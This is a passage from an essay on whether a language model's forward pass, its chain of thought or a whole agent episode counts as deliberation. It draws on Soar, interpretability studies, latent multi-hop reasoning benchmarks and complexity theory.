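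The third step would fail if the model stored its knowledge of state capitals only in layers before the one that writes "Texas", because a pass goes through the layers once, in order.

### Testing two-step recall

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together and a model could have memorised the pair. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text. For example, one question might ask which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They would have to drop it if some document mentions both the actress and the United States.

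Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the network instead. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each has several unrelated functions, so the team trained a replacement model to imitate the feedforward parts with 30 million "features". A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers graph which features activated which others on the way to the answer, then test the graph by changing those features in the original model. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method.

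For the Dallas prompt, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, which combined with "capital" to lead to Austin. Tests supported this path. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

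The swap is the best evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate result, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer Sacramento. The graph also included such a direct link, so the model used both routes at once.

In another prompt, the model had to calculate (4 + 5) * 3. The features for "4 + 5" normally push the model to output 9. Here, other features indicated that a multiplication remained, and the model used the 9 in the next step to get 27. A pass can therefore produce a result but not output it yet, because the problem isn't finished.

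The method gave Lindsey's team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The replacement model copies the attention patterns from the original, and the method does not explain them. So the findings show that two-step recall happens in this model, but not how often.

### A rhyme that spans several passes

The same team studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

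The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise until it reached the end of the line and then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead and changed the words before it to fit. The word "like", for instance, depended on the plan because it sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

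The researchers then injected either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, often with a completely different sentence leading up to it. One poem had a first line about moonlight and a second line that ended in "the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, the second line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In the carrot poem, the injection had an effect only at the line-break token.

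This is the most impressive evidence for the view, since the model had two candidates and wrote towards one of them. But it started the plan in one pass and carried it out over several more. The pass that reads the line break activates the planned word and outputs "His". If every word is one token, "like" comes three passes later and "rabbit" six passes later. Those later passes use attention to read what the first one stored at the line break.

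It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed those features in the other poems, or the model sometimes improvises.

### What models solve without writing anything down

Forbidding written reasoning is another way to find out how much happens inside a pass. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this with 907 competition mathematics problems, mostly from contests for American middle schools. Each prompt contained ten sample problems with answers but no working, and the model had to answer a new problem immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. Some of the problems it solved about half the time would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes, although the model itself produced that estimate.

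Greenblatt then added filler to the prompt, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 percent. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that filler merely acts as an instruction to try harder. Filler didn't help models from before 2024 unless they had special training.

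Filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another list of numbers to work on. All the filler is in the prompt, so the model can process it in the same pass as the problem. Filler allows more parallel computation but doesn't add layers. A calculation at a filler token can still use only what lower layers have produced at earlier tokens.

Competition problems mix recall, arithmetic and insight, so they don't show how many sequential steps the model took. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, measured this more directly with chains of facts. In one question, the model had to name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. The model has to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska, and from Nebraska to the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose the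 facts so that the start and end of a chain were largely unrelated and guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 percent of the time.

| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, with filler | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7 percent on chains of two facts and 3.9 percent on chains of three. With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Models did better when they had to recall and add up separate facts than when each fact depended on the last, although the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. When the facts are separate, the network can look them all up at the same time.

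Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the Gemini figures include some unreported reasoning. Later models may do better than Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from late 2025, but not every new model improves on this task. For example, Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

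Older results were less encouraging. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models invented facts so that memorised pairs could not explain a correct answer. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. One possible explanation is that ordinary training text repeats real facts in many contexts, which makes them available in more layers.

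In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way, and asked whether by 2026 any could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly (168) in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead, number 82. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without, while Opus 4.5 never did. This question adds only one step, turning the sum into an element's name, which suggests that these models are close to the limit of what they can chain in one pass.

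### The limit on depth

The main objection to this view is that a forward pass has a fixed serial depth. Each step that depends on an earlier result needs a later layer, and the example model runs the same 80 layers whether it has to add 2 and 2 or find a winning move in chess.

Layers are a coarse unit, so Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, broke the calculation down into operations on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps, because the pairs can be added in parallel, then the pairs of pairs, and then the two halves. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they arrive at:

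serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the text)

At the model's maximum text length, this comes to 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps. The figure is an upper limit, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. It is over a hundred times the hundred steps that Newell allowed a neural circuit in a second, but most of the steps here are single additions or multiplications.

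A more general version of the objection comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need. Complexity theorists can model a calculation as a circuit of simple gates arranged in layers. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input, without the number of gates growing too fast. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

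A transformer also has a fixed number of layers and does a lot of parallel work in each. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a forward pass of such a network with limited numerical precision can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

The shell game probably exceeds this limit. In a text version, a ball is under one of five cups, and the text lists swaps: first and third, second and fifth, and so on. A person follows the ball one swap at a time, so a list twice as long takes twice as long to follow. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) names the shell game, along with chess in certain notations, among the hardest tasks of this type. The shell game belongs to a class called NC¹, whose circuits may gain layers slowly as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, though this remains unproved. If they are right, any transformer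 with a fixed number of layers will get some long list of swaps wrong in a single pass.

The theorem doesn't specify a length, but Merrill and Sabharwal worked out lengths at which a transformer can still succeed on a broad family of tasks that includes the shell game. It can handle a list of 107 moves with 32 layers and 440,000 moves with 80 layers, the depth of the example model. The length doubles about 12 times over those 48 extra layers, or once every four layers. Eighty layers would be plenty for a practical purpose such as following a game.

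These figures show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that real models have problems much sooner. Suppose a model tracks a situation and updates its picture with each new token. Each updated picture depends on the previous one, so the model has to store it in a higher layer, and with enough updates it runs out of layers. Long before that, the picture is stored too high for the lower layers to use when they process the next tokens.

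They illustrate this with a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly advised him on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether he would find a cash machine at "this bank", it replied that he very likely would. In a study of another model, Gemma 2 9B, researchers found that "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers and was resolved to mean a river bank only in the higher ones. The lower layers therefore began processing the next question with "bank" still ambiguous, and the association with cash machines determined the answer. Newer models rarely make this particular mistake.

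A guessing game shows a similar weakness. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 in its fast mode to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply only "higher" or "lower" to guesses. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three replies. A person who had picked a number would remember it, but the model's replies give no sign that an earlier pass had chosen a number that later passes could use. The rhyme experiment shows that a choice can carry over from one pass to the next, so this failure was not inevitable, but the model can't be relied on to keep a choice it hasn't written down.

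The limit also depends on the network's design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the serial depth of Google's Gemma 4 26B at no more than 21,235 steps. DiffusionGemma, a related diffusion model that makes up to 48 passes over a block of text, could reach 608,016 steps if its intermediate versions don't count as readable text. In practice it stops after 12 to 16 passes. Such a model could do much more serial work before it shows any result, but it would do that work over many passes.

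### Shortcuts through long sequences

Supporters of the view have a good reply to the depth objection. A task that takes a person a thousand sequential steps may not need that many. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies simple machines that have a limited number of states and update their state with every input. The shell game is one example, with a state for each cup the ball can be under. The paper proves that a transformer can always reproduce such a machine's behaviour with far fewer layers than there are inputs.

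The model combines the swaps before applying any of them to the ball. One layer merges the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, turning each pair into a single rearrangement with the same effect. The next layer merges these results in pairs. After ten such layers, 1,024 swaps have become one rearrangement, and the model only has to look up where it sends the ball.

Some machines can be simulated with even fewer layers. To find out whether a light is on after a thousand instructions, each either "flip the switch" or "do nothing", one can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. A transformer can do this in a single layer because attention can count over the whole text at once. Liu's team also found a two-layer solution for tracking a character who moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. But if the moves can put five items in any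 order, as in a shell game with five cups, no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be the same.

Transformers found shortcuts like these with ordinary training, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. But they did badly on sequences longer than those they had trained on, a problem that a network processing the inputs one by one would not have had. The transformers also needed more guidance during training than such networks did.

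This answers the depth objection convincingly for tasks like the shell game, but it gives less support to the claim that a pass deliberates. The width of the network in Liu's general construction grows with the number of states. A shell game with five cups has only five states, while a search through chess positions has far too many for the construction to work. Shortcuts also rely on the text listing all the moves in advance. Someone who deliberates chooses the next move after seeing where the last one led, so there is no list to merge.

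Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed assumptions, circuits with few layers cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. This does not rule out a little planning, such as looking two or three moves ahead.

### A deliberate act or deliberation

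A single forward pass largely meets the first half of the test for deliberation, which is using knowledge to select one operation over others. At a line break in a poem or the start of an answer to a hard problem, the model has real alternatives and draws on a great deal of knowledge to choose among them.

The chains of facts change this verdict less than they seem to. In Newell's Soar architecture, rules in the elaboration phase can trigger further rules before the system chooses, and Newell counted the whole cycle as one deliberate act, however many rounds it contained. Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin looks very much like two rounds of elaboration followed by a selection.

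Soar and a forward pass differ most on the second half, which requires a search that can be revised. A pass has no equivalent of Soar's impasse. It stops after the last layer even if the two best tokens have the same score, and a separate procedure then picks a token, often using a random number.

A single forward pass could in principle deliberate on a small scale, because a later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote. A network could propose an answer in layer 20, find a fault with it in layer 40 and replace it in layer 60. None of the cases that Lindsey and colleagues describe works this way. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and the model switched from one to the other because the researchers had suppressed "rabbit". They could explain only about a quarter of prompts with their tools, so they could easily have missed a short internal search.

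The mathematics results are also inconclusive. Opus 4.5 immediately solved problems that would take a person minutes of trial and error, but it may have used a different method. Lindsey's team found a small example of this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features produced an estimate of about 92, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. A person adding on paper works from right to left and carries the one, but the model computed both parts at the same time and had no intermediate total to correct.

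On present evidence, a forward pass that makes a real choice is a rich deliberate act, but not deliberation. The planned rhyme comes closest to meeting both halves of the test, since there were two candidates and the model built a sentence to reach one of them, but carrying out that plan took a whole line of passes.

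## The view that the chain of thought deliberates

On this view, deliberation begins when a model's output becomes part of its next input. A forward pass resembles one firing of a rule of the form "if the text looks like this, write that next". A single firing is never deliberation, in a person or a machine. But each firing changes the situation, which triggers the next firing, and intermediate results build up. A chain of thought works this way by design. The model writes a step, reads it back, and can then build on it, check it or abandon it.

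Comparing the forward pass to a rule slightly understates what the pass does. In Soar, several rounds of rules can fire before a single choice, and the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin looked like two such rounds. The comparison fits the Common Model better, which allows one deliberate action per cycle. *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (Conway-Smith and West, 2022) links the firing of a rule to the same 50 milliseconds. Under either model, the view requires only that a pass makes one choice and that later choices can build on it.

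### The token loop beside Soar's cycle

A language model writes text in a loop:

1. Read the context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.
2. Run the context through the layers.
3. Select one token, using the scores from the last layer.
4. Append the token to the context.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the token marks the end of the answer.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the loop as a recursion, in which F stands for the whole network and its choice of token:

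text at the start = prompt

text after step k + 1 = text after step k, followed by F(text after step k)

The network computes the same scores every time it reads the same text, but the next token is usually drawn at random from the best candidates.

Soar's loop is easiest to follow on a small puzzle. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses one where the goal is to measure out exactly 1 litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. Each operator fills a jug, empties a jug, or pours one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

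| Phase | Soar, with both jugs empty | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Rules suggest operators and attach preferences to them | The layers score every token in the vocabulary |
| Select | A fixed procedure compares the preferences and picks "fill the 3-litre jug" | A sampling procedure picks one token |
| Apply | Working memory changes from (0, 0) to (0, 3) | The program appends the token to the text |

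Four operators solve the puzzle. The first number is the water in the large jug, the second the water in the small one:

(0, 0) → (0, 3) → (3, 0) → (3, 3) → (5, 1)

Soar and language models also divide work in similar ways. *Score* (2023), which describes a rule engine for a different system, explains that Soar's rules can add to working memory and suggest operators, but only an operator can modify what is already there. Likewise, a language model's layers do a great deal of computation, but only the selected token changes the text.

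One difference is that a Soar operator makes a whole move in the puzzle, while a token is only a fragment of one. Writing "Fill the 3-litre jug, which gives (0, 3)" might take 15 tokens, or a quarter of a second for the example model. Although the token matches Soar's cycle in how it is produced, it takes the whole written move to achieve what an operator does, so a sentence or similar piece of text may be a more useful unit than the token for describing a chain.

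Another difference is that Soar can delete items from working memory. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), applying an operator can create or remove them. A chain of thought only grows, because the model can't take back a token it has produced. Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) saw this as a serious limitation in *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*. But the model can write "that leads nowhere, so go back to (0, 3)" and continue from there. The abandoned attempt stays in the chain, where it may still influence later passes.

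Like a single pass, the token loop has no equivalent of Soar's impasses. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of impasse: a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. A model with no clear preference between two approaches can write that both look possible and try them in turn, but it has to learn this habit from training because nothing in the loop forces it to stop and think.

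### Keys, values and the way back to the first layer

The text is not all that one pass leaves behind for the next. For each token, every layer's attention part computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, itself included, and copies information from their values in proportion to how well they match:

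match with token j = query of the current token · key of token j

information received = sum over all j of (weight of token j × value of token j)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A function called softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.

A token in this kind of model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change its keys and values. The software can therefore store these and reuse them in every later pass. This store is the record of earlier tokens that a slow program in an earlier example kept copying. It also carried the planned "rabbit" from the line break to the end of the line.

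The stored keys and values have the same limitation that caused the river bank mistake, because lower layers can't use what higher layers have computed. If one pass of the example model computes a result in layer 60, later passes can use it only from layer 61 onwards, which leaves 20 layers to build on it. Later passes can't access a result through attention if it first appears in layer 80, the last layer.

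The selected token is the exception, because the next pass takes it in at the first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. All 80 layers are available again for the next step. If every token depends on the one before, a chain of 10,000 tokens can perform

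10,000 tokens × 80 layers = 800,000 layers in sequence

compared with 80 for a single pass.

This route carries little information. A choice among 128,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000, while the keys and values fill two lists of numbers in every layer. The model therefore has to write out a complicated result over several tokens to bring it back to the first layer. A later pass can still use the stored keys and values, which contain information about how the model arrived at what it wrote.

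Experiments with filler tokens show that the content of a chain of thought matters. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as a worked solution would have needed, and did no better than when it answered immediately, because dots carry no intermediate results back into the model. Greenblatt's filler tokens did help newer models somewhat, but only by giving them more room for parallel computation.

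### Following the ball one swap at a time

In the shell game, each pass has little to do if the model can write. Suppose the ball starts under cup 2 of 5, and the model writes down the ball's position after each swap.

| Swap | Position the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 |

To write the fourth position, the model needs only the third position and the fourth swap. Attention can fetch both, and a few layers can compute the result. The five-hundredth position takes no more layers than the fourth. If the model didn't write the intermediate positions, it would have to combine all the swaps in one pass.

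Li and colleagues tested a harder version, in which the model has to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. They trained small transformers from scratch under three conditions. In the first, the model learned to give the answer directly. In the second, it learned to write the result after each rearrangement. In the third, it was trained with the same intermediate results as targets but couldn't read them back as input, so the researchers could check whether a chain of thought helps merely because it gives the model more to learn from.

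Only the models that wrote a chain did well. Without one, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, the same as guessing among five items. The researchers found a similar advantage on two other tasks that probably need sequential steps. One was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. With a chain, a single-layer transformer could do this perfectly.

These experiments isolate the effect of feeding results back, and the third condition makes them convincing. The researchers designed the chains and trained the models to produce them, so the experiments don't show that a model can find the right steps by itself. To save computing time, the researchers also measured how reliably the model predicted each token of a correct chain instead of having it write the whole chain alone.

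### How much each number of written steps adds

Several theorems give general limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do, given suitable weights, as the input gets longer. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰, such as adding and sorting |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Follow any machine with a fixed set of states, including the shell game |
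| About n² | Decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved most of the results in the middle rows. They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing earlier that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) that they probably can't solve without one. The last row comes from several papers that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

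The second row covers chains of about log n steps, which is about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. If each written step is a yes or a no, ten steps allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains. A parallel circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one in which every step follows from the previous ones, so it doesn't have to go through the steps in order. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with limited numerical precision, a model that writes so few steps can solve only problems in the simple circuit classes. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

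A chain gains power when it's too long for this shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. The model writes the output of one gate per step. For example, a circuit with two inputs might have a first gate that reverses input 1 and a second gate that outputs 1 only if input 2 and the first gate's result are both 1. If both inputs are 1, the model writes 0 for the first gate, looks up that 0, and writes 0 for the second. However deep the circuit is, each step only has to look up one or two earlier values and do a trivial calculation.

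The proof for full computers also partly resolves the worry about text that only grows. A Turing machine moves along a tape and overwrites symbols. A language model can't overwrite anything, but it can log every move and every symbol. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the model can then read the tape in three steps: add up all the moves so far to find its current position, look for the last time it was there, and read what it wrote then. Text that only grows can therefore work like erasable memory, as long as the model reliably looks up the latest entry.

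The theorems assume idealised versions of attention and other parts of the network, and they don't establish whether training finds the right weights. Some of the chains would also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² steps is a million tokens long, and the example model would take more than four and a half hours to generate it. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is often infeasible.

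The advantage of linear chains over no chain also still depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In 2026 an OpenAI model resolved several old questions in complexity theory, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists those results as of 7 October, has no title about whether these two classes differ.

These results remove the main objection to a single pass, its fixed depth, but they don't show that a chain of thought deliberates. When a model follows the ball through a thousand swaps, each step is determined by the last, and the model never has to select one operation over another. Newell and colleagues treated the comparisons in Sternberg's letter experiment the same way. A long calculation is deliberation only if there are alternatives to weigh. The jug puzzle has such alternatives, since several moves are possible in every state and some lead back to the start.

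### Thinking in words

Philosophers have compared thinking to silent speech since Plato, whose Socrates defines thought as the soul's conversation with itself. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner applies the idea to language models using a disagreement between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, who both observed that small children talk to themselves. Piaget thought this was immature conversation, which disappears when children learn to talk to others. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems, and that it turns into muttering and finally into inner speech.

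One of Buckner's examples is a child learning to tie shoes, who has to remember a sequence of movements, attend to the right parts of the lace and keep the goal in mind. Many cultures teach a rhyme about rabbit ears and animals going under logs, and the words help the child do all three. A chain of thought seems to help a language model in a similar way, by keeping the goal and the last result available for the next step.

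Liu and Wang (2026), in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, connect inner speech directly with Newell's account of problem solving. Speech is linear, so it puts the steps of a search into a sequence that a thinker can carry out, check and adjust. Liu and Wang cite experiments in which blocking people's inner speech made them worse at tasks that need planning and sustained control. People also write things down when a problem is too much for their memory, and a written chain of thought resembles both inner speech and this use of notes.

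Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, suggests that words might be a good medium for deliberation because language leaves out nearly everything except what matters. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as all of *War and Peace* at about 3. Fewer details leave fewer possible continuations to consider, which makes reasoning across many subjects computationally manageable. He also argues that only AI systems with extensive training in language have been good at such reasoning. In a note from May 2026, he added that models trained to write out their reasoning support his conclusion. If he is right, the narrow route back to the first layer, at 17 bits per token, is less of a handicap than it seems, because the model sends back a compressed statement of what it has found.

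Buckner's argument supports the view less than it first appears. He proposes that language models can serve as a model of inner speech, which is one part of a mind, and denies that they are minds by themselves. In people, inner speech directs other faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention. He finds most of these missing from pure language models like GPT-3, which he calls "agent smoothies" because they blend the perspectives of millions of writers. These models have no lasting goals, no memory from one conversation to the next, and nothing that keeps a plan stable when someone objects to it. He says this description may not fit later systems, and developers have added some of the missing parts.

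Lasting goals matter less in solving a single problem than over a lifetime. The goal of the jug puzzle is in the prompt and stays available in the text until the model finishes, so the chain doesn't need a memory of anything before the prompt. The objection is stronger if the other faculties do the reasoning and speech only coordinates them. Buckner cites research that places most human understanding and reasoning outside the brain's language system. In a language model, the network that produces the words would then also have to do that work, inside the individual passes. The model would still compare and revise results in the chain, but much of the thinking that produces each result would happen between one word and the next.

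### Fast and slow thinking

A popular version of the view is based on the psychological distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and rational. In this version, a language model's immediate answer is System 1 and its chain of thought is System 2.

Early chains of thought didn't fit the second half of this comparison well. In 2023 Knowles and colleagues likened a language model's output to "a thought that pops into a human's mind", and held that asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't change this, because the models still couldn't weigh strategies or backtrack. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) reports research in which models followed the first promising path and rarely explored others. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length. Liu and Wang describe one of them, DeepSeek-R1, as adjusting and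 restructuring its approach partway through a problem, with something close to "aha" moments.

Conway-Smith and West object to the distinction between the two systems. Psychologists often assume that each system's properties always occur together, so that whatever is fast is also automatic, effortless and independent of working memory. In the Common Model, a process can have some of these properties without the others. Both kinds of thinking work by firing rules, and both need working memory. A tired student struggling to stay awake at a conference may be making an effort without any explicit reasoning. Conway-Smith and West conclude that the properties thought to separate the two systems lie on a spectrum. One way to measure effort is to count the cycles a task takes.

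They illustrate this with a contrast from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between 2 + 2 and 17 × 16. Most adults simply know the first answer. For the second, they might work out 17 × 10 = 170 and 17 × 6 = 102, hold both in mind, and add them to get 272. The second problem takes more cycles and uses working memory more, but it needs no separate mechanism.

This objection weakens the popular comparison but fits the token loop very well. A language model uses the same layers and weights whether it answers at once or writes ten thousand tokens first. The two cases differ in the number of passes and in what the model writes. Because deliberation lies on a spectrum, it also doesn't begin at any particular number of tokens. A short chain that tries one move and rejects it involves a little deliberation, while a much longer one that lists the first thousand even numbers involves none.

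### What models write when they reason

Reading chains of thought can therefore help show whether they contain deliberation. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 192,000 reasoning traces (also given as 170,000 in their introduction) from 18 models that work with text, images or sound, and compared them with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. Their coding scheme has 28 elements drawn from research on human reasoning.

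| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties that hold throughout good reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence, thinking in concepts |
| Control over one's own thinking | 5 | Managing goals, choosing a strategy, evaluating progress |
| Ways to organise knowledge | 7 | By sequence, by hierarchy, by cause |
| Operations | 12 | Forward chaining, verification, backtracking |

Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards the goal. Backward chaining starts from the goal and asks what would lead to it. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point to correct the path. The researchers marked where each element occurred in the text, so they could also study their order. In their illustration, a child building a Lego spaceship can't attach the wing and swaps a piece. The wing then collapses, so the child tries a shorter one. This counts as evaluation, verification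 and backtracking, among other things.

The models relied heavily on forward chaining, working step by step with few corrections, while people did more abstract and conceptual thinking. On open-ended problems, such as dilemmas or diagnosing a fault with many possible causes, using a wider range of elements correlated with success, but the models narrowed their range and became more rigid.

The models were capable of more than they did unprompted. When the researchers told them to follow a structure typical of successful traces, such as choosing a strategy first, then thinking about the concepts involved and then about causes, performance on complex problems improved by up to 66.7 percent. Performance on well-defined problems stayed about the same.

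The comparison with people is the weakest part of this evidence, because it rests on only 54 recordings and people who think aloud leave things out. A model's trace may also be incomplete, and whether the written steps lead to the answer at all is a separate question. The contrast between well-defined and open-ended problems within the models' traces is more reliable, because it draws on far more data and doesn't depend on the human recordings.

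A trace that solves the jug puzzle has all the parts of Newell's problem space, even if it goes straight to (5, 1). But a model that takes the straight path may have considered each move and found no reason to turn back, or it may have recited a solution it had seen in training. The trace is much better evidence of a search if the model fills the large jug first, reaches (2, 3), notes that it is taking a longer route and returns to the start, because it has then dropped one option after examining the result.

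By this standard, some chains of thought deliberate and others are long series of deliberate acts or plain calculations. The heavy use of forward chaining suggests that many of the traces Kargupta and colleagues collected belong to the second kind, especially on open-ended problems, where search would help most. Their study dates from November 2025, so it includes no model released in 2026. Newer models may search more, but finding out would require coding their traces in the same way.

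## The view that the whole agent episode deliberates

A chain of thought can correct only the mistakes that the model can detect by rereading its own text. If the model starts from the false assumption that a function takes three inputs, it can reason for 10,000 tokens without meeting anything that contradicts it. An agent can run the program and read the error message. On this view, deliberation requires such feedback from the world, so the agent episode is the shortest unit of AI computation that acts for reasons.

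The case for this view starts from the smaller units' lack of lasting goals and memory. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal that outlasts any single step, remembers what has already failed, and keeps to a plan until there is evidence against it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model keeps nothing from one call (a single request and the model's reply) to the next. The program around the model has to store the goal, the notes and the results so far, and include them in each new call. A chain of thought happens inside one call, so its plans survive only if the program saves them. Buckner found that pure language models lacked lasting goals and memory, among other things, and the agent loop can supply both.

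An agent can also respond to the results of its own actions. A fact is someone's reason for acting if they would have acted differently had the fact been otherwise. By this definition, when an agent drops its plan because a test failed, the failed test is its reason. A chain of thought can depend on facts in its prompt, but not on what happens when someone follows its advice.

### The decision cycle of a language agent

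Sumers' group took their design, CoALA, largely from Soar and similar architectures. They treat each call as one firing of a rule:

prompt → prompt + continuation, with probability P(continuation, given the prompt)

In the token loop, a rule corresponded to one forward pass, but here it corresponds to a call, which may contain a whole chain of thought. Even a fixed series of calls can be useful, as in self-critique, where the model writes an answer, criticizes it, and then writes a better one. An agent's series isn't fixed in advance, because each call depends on the result of the last action.

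CoALA divides an agent's memory into four kinds, which a coding agent might use like this:

| Memory | Contents | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current goal, recent observations, results of reasoning | The bug report and the latest test output |
| Episodic | Past experiences | A log of last week's attempt |
| Semantic | Facts about the world | Notes on how the project is organised |
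| Procedural | Skills | The model's weights and the agent's own program |

The agent uses these memories in a cycle of four steps:

1. Propose. The model suggests one or more actions, such as "edit this file" or "run the tests".
2. Evaluate. If there are several candidates, each gets a value. It can come from a fixed rule, from the probability the model assigns to the action, or from written reasoning about what would happen next.
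3. Select. The program takes the best candidate, draws one at random with better ones more likely, or holds a majority vote. It can also reject them all and go back to the first step.
4. Execute. The program carries out the action and adds the result to working memory.

In CoALA, the program itself can reject every candidate action and force the agent to consider the choice again. This resembles an impasse in Soar, and neither a forward pass nor the token loop has an equivalent.

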